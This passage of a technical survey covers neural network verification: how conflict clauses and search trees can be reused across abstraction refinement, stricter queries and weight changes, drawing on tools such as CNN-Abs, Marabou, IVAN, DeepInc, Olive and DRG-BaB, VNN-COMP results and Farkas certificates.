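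CNN-Abs was tested in 2022 on three handwritten-digit networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, using 900 robustness queries and a one-hour limit. It solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone, and its average time was 15.7% lower on the queries that both solved. Almost all of the benefit came on UNSAT queries, which usually needed few refinements. On SAT queries, refinement often restored the full network.

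This is probably because the first round cuts every path from the real input to the output, so the input that the verifier returns has no influence on the violation it found. Whether the same input also violates the property on N is therefore largely luck.

### Why clauses survive in CNN-Abs

Every clause that is valid on N' stays valid when CNN-Abs restores neurons. A violation on N'' consists of an input and values for the neurons that are still free. Each restored neuron computes a value within its old bounds, because those bounds cover everything it can compute from the box, so N' allows the same value. With these values, all later neurons receive the same sums in both networks and have the same phases. Any violation on N'' is therefore also a violation on N' and satisfies every clause learned there. No renaming or guards are necessary.

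We can check this on the worked example by cutting the edges into w. The weighted sum at w can then take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, and v1 and v2 disappear. On the input (1, 1), a weighted sum of −0.5 makes w inactive and gives an output of 0.5. So "w must be active" is not a valid clause on N', and a sound verifier cannot learn it. It can still learn "z must be active", because the output is at most 0.05 when z is inactive, and this clause remains valid on N.

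The argument depends on CNN-Abs abstracting only one layer, so that a restored neuron depends on exact values. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest abstracting several layers as future work. A restored neuron might then receive values from free neurons in an earlier layer and exceed its old bound. A verifier could prevent this by keeping the old bound as an explicit constraint in N''. This excludes no real violation, because the neuron stays within that bound in the original network.

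### Adding constraints and replacing them

We can describe a network as a list of constraints, one for each neuron, and a clause as a consequence of the list and the query. If refinement only adds constraints, every earlier consequence still follows. Restoring edges in CNN-Abs adds constraints, because the restored neurons' equations limit values that were previously free. Splitting or unfreezing a neuron replaces constraints, so earlier consequences may no longer follow. In the worked example, the split gave w a new equation, which invalidated a conclusion drawn from the old one.

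The choice is partly one of formulation. Instead of freezing v1 at 1, a verifier could let it vary freely between 0 and 1.

| | v1 frozen at 1 | v1 free between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for which y > 0.4 is possible | x1 + x2 > 1.85 | x1 + x2 > 1.85 |
| Weighted sum of w at (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| "w must be active" is valid on N' | yes | no |
| Clauses after v1 returns | need the guards | all remain valid |

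The first row is the same because raising an inc neuron never lowers the output, so if any value of v1 allows a violation, its upper bound does too. The two versions therefore give the same verdict, but the free version has an extra variable and leaves w's phase open, so the verifier may have to split on w. The free version simplifies N' less, but it produces clauses that the verifier can keep.

Merging can be rewritten in the same way. The verifier keeps the merged neuron v and represents each inc member by a variable with its own outgoing weights and any value from 0 to v. This again gives the same verdict as the ordinary merge. To split off a member, the verifier adds that member's exact ReLU equation and keeps v. This preserves all clauses if the values arriving at v are non-negative. The abstract query has as few ReLUs as before, but it has one variable for every member, so its linear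 programs are larger. None of these papers tests whether the saved search would make up for the larger programs.

Another option is to keep every neuron and approximate only the ReLUs. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) calls this dataflow abstraction, in contrast to structural methods that change the network. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum may lie between −4 and 4, the verifier bounds its output from above by the straight line from (−4, 0) to (4, 4). A case split constrains the neuron to be active on one branch and inactive on the other, which removes this approximation error on both.

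Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. Suppose the neuron above has a weighted sum of 0 in the counterexample. The line allows an output of 2, but the true value is 0, so the error is 2. Another neuron has a wider range, from −2 to 18, but its weighted sum is 8, where the error is only 1. If both neurons have the same effect on the network's output, their method splits the first, whereas a rule based on width would split the second. Each literal refers to the same neuron of N, with the same weights, throughout the search, so a split does not change the meaning of earlier conflict clauses.

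## Reusing conflicts when the network stays the same

Many verification tasks involve a series of queries about one network. For example, to find the largest disturbance a classifier tolerates, a verifier tests one radius after another around the same input. The weights don't change between queries, so the phase guards of residual reasoning are unnecessary and only the queries need to be compared. Elsaleh and colleagues worked out when a conflict from one query remains valid in another and implemented the method in Marabou.

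### Stricter queries

Let X(q) be the input region of a query q, and let Y(q) be the set of outputs that count as a violation. A query q2 is a refinement of q1 if both concern the same network f and

X(q2) ⊆ X(q1) and Y(q2) ⊆ Y(q1).

"Refinement" here means making a query stricter, not splitting a merged neuron. For a query y > c, shrinking the input box or raising the threshold c gives a refinement. If two queries have boxes that only partly overlap, neither refines the other.

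The theorem states that every conflict clause for q1 is also a conflict clause for q2. The proof, sketched earlier, is that an input x that violates q2 and follows a trail would also violate q1 and follow the same trail there, which is impossible if the trail is infeasible for q1. It has three steps:

1. x lies in X(q2), and therefore in X(q1);
2. f(x) lies in Y(q2), and therefore in Y(q1);
3. x follows the same trail in q1, because the same neurons compute the same values from it.

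Steps 2 and 3 both rely on the network staying the same. When a verifier splits a neuron, step 2 still works because N' never outputs less than N''. Step 3 fails, however, because a later neuron may change phase, as w did in the worked example.

The order of the queries also matters. In the three-neuron network from the first section, a verifier can safely reuse clauses learned for y > 3 when it checks y > 4, but reusing clauses learned for y > 4 to check y > 3 produced the false UNSAT.

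### The conflict pool and the SAT solver

The tool stores each query's conflicts in a shared pool under that query's identifier. A new query comes with a list of earlier queries whose conflicts it may inherit. Before the search begins, the tool loads those conflicts as clauses into a fresh instance of CaDiCaL, a solver for propositional logic.

1. Marabou computes bounds under the current trail. If they exclude a violation, the tool records the trail as a conflict, unless this query's part of the pool already holds a subset of it, and abandons the node.
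2. If the bounds are inconclusive, the tool passes every phase known so far to the SAT solver, including phases that follow from the bounds.
3. If these phases contradict the stored clauses, the tool abandons the node. Otherwise, unit propagation may fix further phases, which Marabou adds as new bounds.
4. Marabou splits on a neuron that is still undecided.

Running a full SAT solver in step 2 finds more contradictions than unit propagation alone. For example, the four two-literal clauses behind the earlier false UNSAT are jointly unsatisfiable. A SAT solver detects this at the root, but unit propagation infers nothing from them until one phase is known.

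This matters because the implementation does not shorten its conflicts. A clause that lists a whole trail can't prune anything in the run that produced it, because every other branch of that search tree takes the opposite phase from the refuted branch at some split, which already satisfies the clause. In a later query, such clauses are useful as a group. If the earlier run refuted every leaf below some node, its clauses together rule out that node's trail. The SAT solver can detect this as soon as the new search reaches the same phases, in any order, and the search then skips the whole subtree.

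Conflicts found with the help of inherited clauses hold for the current query and its refinements, but not necessarily for the looser queries that supplied those clauses. Storing each conflict under the query that produced it makes it possible to check where the conflict can be reused.

### Inheriting only from larger radii

The local robustness radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input that changes the network's answer. A verifier finds it by a kind of binary search. An UNSAT result at radius ε raises the lower limit to ε, and a SAT result lowers the upper limit to the distance of the counterexample. The queried radius goes up and down during the search, so the most recent query is often the wrong one to reuse conflicts from.

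For example, suppose both inputs of the three-neuron network range from −ε to ε and the condition is still y > 3. The largest output is 2ε, so the property holds up to ε = 1.5. Suppose also that the search starts between 0 and 4 and that each counterexample lies at a corner of its box.

| Query | ε | Largest y | Answer | May inherit from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | SAT | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | UNSAT | 1 |
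| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | UNSAT | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.5 | SAT | 1 |
| 5 | 1.625 | 3.25 | SAT | 1 and 4 |

While solving query 1, the verifier may refute "v1 active, v2 inactive" before finding a counterexample, since y is at most 2 there. It can reuse the resulting clause in queries 2 to 5. In query 2, it refutes all four combinations of v1 and v2, but only for ε = 1. If it reused those conflicts in query 4, the SAT solver would report a contradiction at the root, even though the input (1.75, 1.75) gives an output of 3.5.

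After an UNSAT answer, the search only tries larger radii, so it never reuses that query's conflicts. This loses nothing, because every refinement of an UNSAT query is also UNSAT and needs no search. The conflicts worth inheriting therefore come from searches that ended early, with either a counterexample or a timeout. Conflicts from a search that timed out are just as reliable, since the verifier had already proved each one before it stopped.

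After a timeout at the midpoint, the procedure tries a point a quarter of the way up the remaining interval. If that also times out, it tries the point three quarters of the way up. The search at the lower point can reuse conflicts learned at the midpoint, but the search at the upper point cannot.

### The experiments

Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with and without conflict reuse.

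The first was the robustness radius, for 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The search stopped when the two limits were within 0.001 of each other.

The second was input splitting, in which a verifier cuts the box in half whenever a query times out. Each half is a refinement of its parent and inherits all its ancestors' conflicts. The queries came from training a neural certificate, a function meant to show that a spacecraft docking controller reaches its target while avoiding unsafe states. Of the 680 queries, 491 needed splitting. The first attempt at each query had a limit of 5 seconds, and each split multiplied that limit by 1.5, with total time capped at 1,200 seconds per query.

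In the third task, the verifier looked for a small set of input features that, when held at their values, guarantees a traffic-sign classification however the other features vary. After a SAT answer or a timeout, the procedure fixes more features, which shrinks the input region, so the next query can inherit conflicts. After an UNSAT answer, it tries a different group of features, and the new query is not a refinement of the last one. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts that a later query could inherit.

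| | Robustness radius | Input splitting | Feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 491 | 70 |
| Average without reuse | 315.6 s | 84.1 s | 848.52 features |
| Average with reuse | 233.5 s | 43.9 s | 844.21 features |
| Solved without reuse | 160 | 489 | – |
| Solved with reuse | 185 | 491 | – |
| Conflicts recorded per task | 107.4 | 7.9 | 92.14 |
| Propagations per task | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.30 |

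Here, a propagation means one instance of inherited clauses closing a node or fixing a phase. The numbers for feature sets are the sizes of the sets found, so smaller is better.

Reuse cut the average time by 26% on the first task and by 47% on the second. On the third, it made the sets only half a percent smaller, and the gain was in speed. For about the first 20 seconds, reuse was level with the version without it or slightly behind, but afterwards it tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

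Propagations were rare relative to the time saved, which averaged about 10 seconds per propagation on the first task and 24 on the second. One propagation near the root can remove a large subtree, and the time limits probably magnify the effect in input splitting. If a query finishes just inside its 7.5-second limit, the verifier avoids two further queries of up to 11.25 seconds each, as well as anything below them. The two extra queries solved with reuse explain little of the gain, because even at the full 1,200 seconds they would add only about 5 seconds to the baseline's average.

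Part of the saving may come from another change Elsaleh and colleagues made to Marabou, which lets a series of queries share one encoding of the network. They do not report whether the baseline had this feature. Over 80% of the robustness tasks remained unsolved with or without reuse.

Their implementation could be improved by using shorter conflicts, which would match more branches. They also suggest using the conflicts to choose splits, for instance by favouring neurons that appear in many of them.

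### Relaxing each ReLU

Verifiers that approximate each ReLU numerically also keep the network N unchanged, although they abstract and refine.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum s lies between l and u, where l < 0 and u > 0. The verifier replaces the ReLU with two linear bounds. The neuron's output is at most u(s − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u, and at least αs, for any slope α the verifier chooses between 0 and 1. Combining these bounds layer by layer gives a linear upper bound on y in terms of the inputs. The verifier can maximise this bound over a box by setting each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end otherwise.

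We can try this on the three-neuron network with inputs between −2 and 2 and the condition y > 3. On the trail "v1 active, v2 inactive", x1 is at least 0 and x2 is at most 0. The sum of v3, which is −x1 − x2, then lies between −2 and 2, so v3 outputs at most (−x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding v1's output, x1, gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2, but the looser bound of 3 is enough to refute the trail without splitting v3. The verifier records the clause (¬r1 ∨ r2).

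A bound of 3 would not rule out the condition y > 2.5. The relaxed output reaches 3 at x1 = 2, x2 = −2, but the real output there is 2, so this counterexample is spurious. The error comes from v3, whose upper line gives 1 where the true value is 0. Splitting v3 removes the error and lowers the bound to 2 in both cases. This is the CEGAR loop again, with a case split as the refinement step.

The clause (¬r1 ∨ r2) holds for N, although the verifier proved it on an approximation. For every input, each neuron's true value lies between its two lines, so the relaxation includes N's actual computation. If the relaxation allows no violation on a trail, N has none there. Later splits tighten the intervals and change the lines, but the clause still holds for N. Clauses learned on a merged network have no such guarantee, which is why the clause about w failed in the worked example.

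The clause also remains valid when the query changes, under the theorem above. A smaller box changes the intervals and lines, but a verifier needs these only to prove new clauses.

### Choosing splits from the counterexample

Li and colleagues built this loop into the verifier α,β-CROWN as DRG-BaB, short for "directional relaxation gap" and "branch and bound". Branch and bound is a search that combines case splits with bounds. DRG-BaB uses the input where the linear bound is worst as its counterexample, which takes almost no extra computation. It finds this point over the whole input box, so once the verifier has split on neurons deeper in the network, the point may not be consistent with the current trail. This can lead to a poor split but not to a wrong answer.

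The verifier then scores each undecided neuron by multiplying its weight in the linear bound by the gap between its upper line and its true output at the counterexample. A neuron scores zero if the bound uses its lower line. The verifier can adjust the slope of the lower line without a split, but the ends of the interval completely determine the upper line.

Li and colleagues motivate the score with the pair of neurons described earlier, a case they call "wide but tight", in which the neuron with the wider range (−2 to 18) has a smaller error at the counterexample than the one with the narrower range (−4 to 4). The example doesn't quite show that a counterexample is necessary, because a rule that compared each neuron's largest gap would also pick the narrow one. The gap of a relaxed ReLU is largest where its sum is 0, and there it is 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2 for the narrow one. The experiments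 are better evidence for using the counterexample. Using the largest gap instead of the gap at the counterexample raised the average number of branches from 8 to 11,385 on one image network and from 52,884 to 96,097 on another. On the first network, however, measuring the gap at the centre of the input region gave an average of 11, almost as good as the counterexample.

The main comparison is with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Each pair below lists BaBSR first and DRG-BaB second.

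| Network | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 9.80 / 7.07 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 / 52,884 | 5 / 4 | 25.18 / 30.90 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 / 48,757 | 52 / 50 | 40.66 / 29.37 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 / 996 | 0 / 0 | 8.53 / 9.64 |

The averages improved on two networks and got worse on the other two, while the medians hardly changed, so a few very hard queries determine whether the average improves. FSB, a rule that is slower to choose each split because it tries out candidates first, needed the fewest branches on average on all four networks and the least time on the last three.

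DRG-BaB does not store conflicts. A developer could add Elsaleh and colleagues' conflict pool without a new soundness argument, but the two methods might not help each other much. DRG-BaB chooses splits based on the counterexample, which changes with the query. A later search may therefore split on different neurons, and the stored clauses would apply less often.

### A precedent in hardware verification

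Engineers have long reused clauses across abstraction steps when verifying chips. A circuit stores its state in latches, each of which holds one bit and has a rule for its next value. An abstraction drops the rules for most latches and lets those bits take any value. When a counterexample is spurious, the verifier restores the rules for some of the latches involved.

Restoring a rule only adds constraints, as restoring edges does in CNN-Abs, so a single solver instance can work through the whole sequence of abstractions and keep its learned clauses. A case split on a relaxed ReLU has the same effect because it adds a condition and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

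Hardware verifiers also remove rules. When the solver shows that no violation is possible within a certain number of steps, the verifier can remove the rules for any latches that played no part in the proof, leaving those latches free again. This could invalidate learned clauses. A common remedy is to give each latch rule a switch, a variable e that must be true for the rule to apply. The solver then works with "¬e, or the rule holds", and every clause it derives from the rule contains ¬e. When the switch is off, e is false, so these clauses are automatically true and exclude nothing. The switches also show which rules a proof used, so the solver doesn't have to write out the proof.

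The same device would make clauses safe when a verifier splits a merged neuron, but it would save little work. A clause that depends on the old equation of w would include the switch for that equation. The split gives w a new equation, so the verifier would turn the old switch off, and the clause would have no further effect.

### Which verifiers lead

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on shared benchmarks with equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year's main track with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, followed with 2,278.6. PyRAT scored 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT 1,725.5. Marabou was not among the 13 entrants. The best tools compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and refine them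 by branch and bound, so they keep the network unchanged throughout the search.

NeuralSAT, the entrant built around clause learning, had come second a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Its fall to fourth place is weak evidence against clause learning, because both reports list the same version of its code, while the tools that overtook it were new or had changed. NeuralSAT ranked third for UNSAT answers and seventh for SAT answers, which fits the view that clauses help mainly with refutation. It also had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. The report doesn't give a cause for these results.

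Reusing conflicts would make a verifier's mistakes more serious. If rounding errors lead it to refute a branch that contains a violation, the mistake normally affects one query, but once the false conflict is in a shared pool, every query that inherits it may be wrong too.

The competition scores each query separately, so its results can't show how much conflict reuse would help. They do suggest a limit, because many queries can be solved without case splits and so produce no conflicts to reuse. An entrant called SuperSimple, which tries an adversarial attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 queries in the main track, about half the winner's 3,164.

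Elsaleh and colleagues write that their method can be added to any branch-and-bound verifier, but they tested it only in Marabou. The leading tools process thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor, while SAT solvers normally run on the main processor. Li and colleagues rejected exact linear programming for their counterexamples because of this mismatch. Calling a SAT solver at every node might have the same problem, unless the verifier checks the clauses in large batches or only near the root, where a successful check saves the most work.

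## Using an earlier search as a guide when the weights have changed

Developers often change a network after verifying it. They may quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits), prune it (set some weights to zero) or retrain it on inputs it got wrong. The neurons stay the same, but nearly every weight may differ. Elsaleh and colleagues' theorem requires an unchanged network, and residual reasoning requires changes that move the output in a known direction, which new weights may not do. Neither therefore guarantees that the old clauses still hold, but a verifier can use its record of earlier splits to guide the new search.

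### The same record as clauses and as cases to check

The three-neuron network from the first section shows the difference. Both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the query is whether y > 4 is possible. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately and adds the results has to split on v1 and v2, after which it refutes all four combinations. The changed network doubles the weight from v1 to the output.

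| Leaf of the old tree | Bound on y, old weights | Bound on y, new weights | Largest y, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 active | 4 | 6 | 6, at (2, 2) |
| v1 active, v2 inactive | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| v1 inactive, v2 active | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| v1 and v2 inactive | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the verifier keeps the four refutations as clauses, it wrongly returns UNSAT at the root. If it keeps only the tree, it checks all four leaves with the new weights and finds the violation at (2, 2).

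The new bound of 6 no longer refutes the second leaf, so the verifier must also split on v3, after which it can show that y is at most 4. An outdated tree can slow the search in this way, but it cannot cause a wrong answer. Each split covers both phases of a neuron, so every input belongs to some leaf on any network with these neurons. The verifier returns UNSAT only when it has refuted every leaf using the current weights.

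### How IVAN edits the tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) implements this idea in a tool called IVAN. At each node, the underlying verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. For a query y > c, the margin is c − y, and a bound of zero or more refutes the branch. IVAN saves these bounds with the tree and uses them to measure how much each split helped.

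1. Score each split by how much it raised the bound, using the child that improved less. If the parent's bound is −7 and the children's are −6 and −2, the score is 1.
2. Remove every split whose score is at or below a threshold θ. The node takes over the subtree of the child whose bound was closer to its own, here the child at −6, and IVAN discards the other subtree.
3. Check every leaf of the shortened tree on the changed network.
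4. If a leaf remains undecided, split it further. To choose the neuron r, IVAN combines the verifier's usual score H(r) with the average score H_obs(r) of earlier splits on r:

   α·H(r) + (1 − α)·(H_obs(r) − θ), with α between 0 and 1.

When step 2 discards a subtree, IVAN also removes the phase condition that separated it from its sibling, so the remaining leaves cover the inputs of both. If IVAN kept that condition on the sibling, some inputs would never be checked.

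In the paper's small example, the original search visits nine nodes, five of them leaves. A search from scratch on the changed network also takes nine bound computations. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and starting from the shortened tree takes three.

Ugare and colleagues prove that IVAN's UNSAT answers are correct for any changed network with the same neurons, and that the search ends because no path can split the same neuron twice. Neither proof depends on how good the old tree is or how much the weights have changed.

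### When the old tree is good enough

The size of the change does affect speed. For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues calculate how much the weights can change before the old tree might stop working. With a single output, the limit is

δ ≤ |m| / η,

where δ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, m is the lowest margin bound among the leaves, and η is the greatest length of the vector of values entering the last layer. If m is 0.5 and η is 10, the old leaves still suffice for any change up to 0.05.

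A verifier that reuses the whole search tree computes one bound per leaf instead of one per node. A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so this saves at most about half the work. Larger savings must come from removing splits or choosing better ones, or from cases where a search from scratch would have built a larger tree.

### IVAN's results

The main experiments used five image classifiers, with 56 to 100 robustness queries for each. The table shows the speedup over the same verifier without reuse, so values below 1 mean IVAN was slower. For the last three columns, the experimenters randomly changed every weight by the given percentage.

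| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The gains shrink as the change grows, and at 10% IVAN was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than quantization or fine-tuning usually causes. They report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for quantized networks, though the ten figures in the table give 2.2.

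A few hard queries account for most of the gain. On the fully connected network with 16-bit weights, 83 of the 100 queries had speedups below 1.2, but together they took only 16 seconds. One other query fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN reduced its tree from 345 nodes to 28. Without that query, the speedup for this network would be about 2.7 instead of 4.4.

Reusing the tree without removing any splits was much less effective. It gave speedups of 1.02 and 1.08 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and on the wide network with 8-bit weights it ran at only 0.75 times the speed of starting over. On ACAS Xu, where the verifier divides the input box instead of fixing phases, the full method was 9.5 times as fast as starting over with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights.

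### Testing whether an old refutation still works

IVAN recomputes the bounds at each leaf without using the verifier's earlier refutation of that leaf. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, also try to reuse the refutation itself. Their tool, DeepInc, extends Marabou, which refutes a branch by finding a linear equation that cannot hold within the current bounds.

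For example, suppose the equation is y = 2a − b, a violation requires y ≥ 5, and the bounds are a ≤ 2 and b ≥ 0. Then y is at most 4, which contradicts y ≥ 5. If retraining changes the equation to y = 2.2a − b, the upper bound on y is 4.4 and the refutation still works. If the equation becomes y = 2.6a − b, the upper bound is 5.2 and the refutation fails, unless the verifier can tighten the bound on a. For instance, a ≤ 1.9 would lower the upper bound on y to 4.94.

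DeepInc tests each refuted leaf as follows.

1. It computes bounds for the changed network under the leaf's trail.
2. It solves a linear program that approximates the undecided ReLUs. If this has no solution, the leaf is refuted.
3. Otherwise, it uses linear programming to tighten the bounds on the variables in the old equation.
4. It rearranges the changed network's equations into the old form and checks whether the corresponding equation still gives a contradiction.
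5. If the test fails, it runs Marabou's ordinary search on that branch.

A successful test is therefore a new proof about the changed network. If a test fails, the verifier must search the branch, which may or may not contain a violation. Yang and colleagues prove that DeepInc gives the correct answer whichever tests fail.

If the original answer was SAT, DeepInc first searches the branch that contained the old counterexample. It then searches the branches that the old run never reached, starting with those whose trails differ least, and finally the refuted ones. In one of the paper's examples, the original network violates the property, and the same stored tree leads to different answers for two modified versions. On the first, DeepInc finds a violation in the old counterexample's branch after a single step. On the second, it refutes all four leaves and returns UNSAT.

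The experiments used five ACAS Xu networks and seven properties, with some or all of the weights randomly changed by up to 5%. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half as long in total. When all the weights were changed, the tests succeeded on 86% to 89% of the refuted leaves at each size of change. The largest gains came on SAT queries, where DeepInc was about 42 times as fast as Marabou, compared with 1.6 times on UNSAT queries. The paper's abstract attributes the large gains to properties that hold, but in the results they come from finding counterexamples. Whenever DeepInc was slower on a SAT query, the new counterexample was outside the old branch.

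These experiments provide little evidence that the tool is correct, because every changed network gave the same answer as the original, so a tool that repeated the old answers would have been right every time.

The version of DeepInc used in the experiments also skipped the rearrangement in step 4, because Yang and colleagues found that it rarely helped. Tighter bounds were usually enough to refute the leaf using another equation. In practice, the useful part of the old proof was mostly the list of branches, which IVAN also keeps.

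### Looking for counterexamples first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, present a tool called Olive that first checks the leaves most likely to contain a violation, which IVAN doesn't try to do. Olive ranks the nodes of the old tree by their depth and by the verifier's margin bound. A strongly negative bound suggests a violation, and a deep node is less likely to give a false alarm because more of its phases are fixed.

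One version of Olive always follows the most promising branch. The other sometimes explores less promising branches too, in case the changed network behaves differently from the original. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 1,445 queries about 15 quantized or pruned networks. Olive had a clear advantage over IVAN on queries with a counterexample and was about as fast on the rest. This is expected, because the verifier must refute every leaf to answer UNSAT, whatever order it visits them in.

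*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), a related method for a single network, gives a node a score of minus infinity when its margin bound is positive, since the node then cannot contain a counterexample. If the weights have changed, the verifier may use that score to move the node to the end of the queue but not to skip it, because the bound was computed for the old weights.

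### Proof templates

Some methods reuse a proof about part of the network. A proof template is a set of values at an intermediate layer for which the remaining layers always give an acceptable output. If a new query can only produce values inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates for reuse on the same network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended them to quantized and pruned versions of the network with a tool called FANC.

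Suppose a hidden value h feeds the output y = 2h, and a violation is y > 7. The range from 0 to 3 is a valid template because y is then at most 6. If retraining raises the weight to 2.5, the same range allows y = 7.5 and the template is no longer valid. The smaller range from 0 to 2.8 is still valid, and it covers a query that limits h to between 0.5 and 2.4. Before using a template on a changed network, the verifier therefore has to prove that the template is valid for the new later layers. This saves work overall if many queries can share the result.

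FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the verifier DeepZ alone. It works with incomplete verifiers, which may fail to settle a query, and handles only certain kinds of input change, such as altered image patches and rotations.

Templates don't always save time, because the verifier must also check whether each query fits one. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, present FastCert, which automatically chooses which layers use templates and skips templates where they are unlikely to help. The abstract gives an average speedup of 1.3 over an existing template method, but the results section gives 1.13, with a range from 0.98 to 1.5.

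### When the old verdict can stay

A verifier can keep its old verdict if it proves that the two networks are close enough. Doubling v1's weight in the three-neuron network adds at most 2 to the output. The original output never exceeded 4, so the new output cannot exceed 6. A query with y > 6 is therefore UNSAT, and the verifier doesn't need to search again. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops methods for reasoning about such differences to prove that a pruned and retrained network behaves like the original.

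A bound on the outputs alone doesn't preserve conflict clauses, because the phases of hidden neurons may still differ.

### Carrying a search tree across a neuron split

IVAN, DeepInc and Olive all require both networks to have the same neurons. Yang and colleagues mention abstraction refinement as a possible application but leave changes in network structure to future work. The rest of this section is therefore reasoning from the methods above, not a published result.

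When refinement splits an abstract neuron v into v1 and v2, an old case split on v no longer refers to a neuron in the network. A verifier can replace it with a case split on v1 and, where v1 is inactive, another on v2. For an inc neuron, it makes sense to attach the old subtree for "v active" wherever v1 or v2 is active, and the old subtree for "v inactive" where both are inactive. If those subtrees had A and B leaves respectively, the new tree has 2A + B leaves. Any such tree covers every input, so a poor translation can only slow the verifier down.

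In the worked example with a threshold of 0.4, suppose the verifier split N' on v, then w, then z. The old tree has four leaves and the new one has seven.

| Leaf on N' | Result on N' | Leaves on N'' | Must the verifier check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v inactive | refuted | 1 | yes |
| v active, w inactive | refuted | 2 | yes |
| v and w active, z inactive | refuted | 2 | no, the guards hold |
| v, w and z active | spurious counterexample | 2 | yes |

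The first leaf becomes "v1 and v2 inactive", which contains the real violation (1, 1). The translated clause from the worked example would have excluded this violation, but the verifier finds it when it checks the leaf. Residual reasoning and tree reuse can therefore be combined so that the verifier keeps the old refutation where the guards hold and checks the remaining leaves again.

The example also shows that the old tree can be a poor guide. Both DeepInc and Olive would probably start with the branch where N' had its counterexample, but that branch contains no violation on N''. The new tree is larger than necessary too, since a fresh search needs only three leaves.

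A translation that takes less computation drops the split on v and keeps one of its subtrees, as IVAN does with unhelpful splits. If it keeps the "v active" subtree, three leaves remain. The old refutations in that subtree assumed that v was active, so they don't fully cover the new leaves, and the verifier would have to check all three again.

It is unclear whether this would save time. A neuron split changes few weights, but it can change them a lot, as it did in the worked example. IVAN was often slower after much smaller changes, although those affected every weight. It also gained little on trees of five nodes or fewer, and AR4's searches averaged about that size. So carrying over the tree would probably help only on queries harder than most in AR4's experiments.

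## Checking an earlier proof again with certificates

The guards sometimes reject a clause that is still valid, and a verifier that carries a search tree across a split still has leaves to refute again. In both cases, if the verifier knows why a branch failed the first time, it can test whether the same reason applies to the new network. If the branch failed because of a linear contradiction, the verifier can record the reason as a list of numbers called a Farkas certificate.

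### Farkas certificates

Once a verifier has fixed some phases, it has a set of linear equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. To show that these have no solution, it multiplies each equation by some number and adds the results. This gives a new equation of the form

c1·x1 + c2·x2 + … = 0.

The left side is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this maximum is below 0, the equation cannot hold, so the branch is infeasible. The list of multipliers is the certificate. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints, guarantees that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution.

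Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with two neurons in a row. The inputs are x1, between 2 and 3, and x2, between −1 and 1. The first neuron has weighted sum s1 = x1 − x2 and output v1. The second has weighted sum s2 = −2v1 and output y. The query is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. On the branch where both neurons are active, v1 equals s1 and s2 is at least 0.

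| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − s1 = 0 | −2 |
| s1 − v1 = 0 | −2 |
| −2v1 − s2 = 0 | 1 |
| Sum: −2x1 + 2x2 − s2 = 0 | |

The largest value of the sum is −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0 = −2, so the sum cannot equal 0. To confirm this, a checker only has to multiply, add and compare the result with 0, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers.

### Proof trees and lemmas

A certificate refutes one leaf of the search tree. To prove UNSAT for a whole query, the verifier stores a proof tree that copies the search tree, with a case split at each inner node and a certificate at each leaf. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases of a ReLU and that every certificate refutes its leaf.

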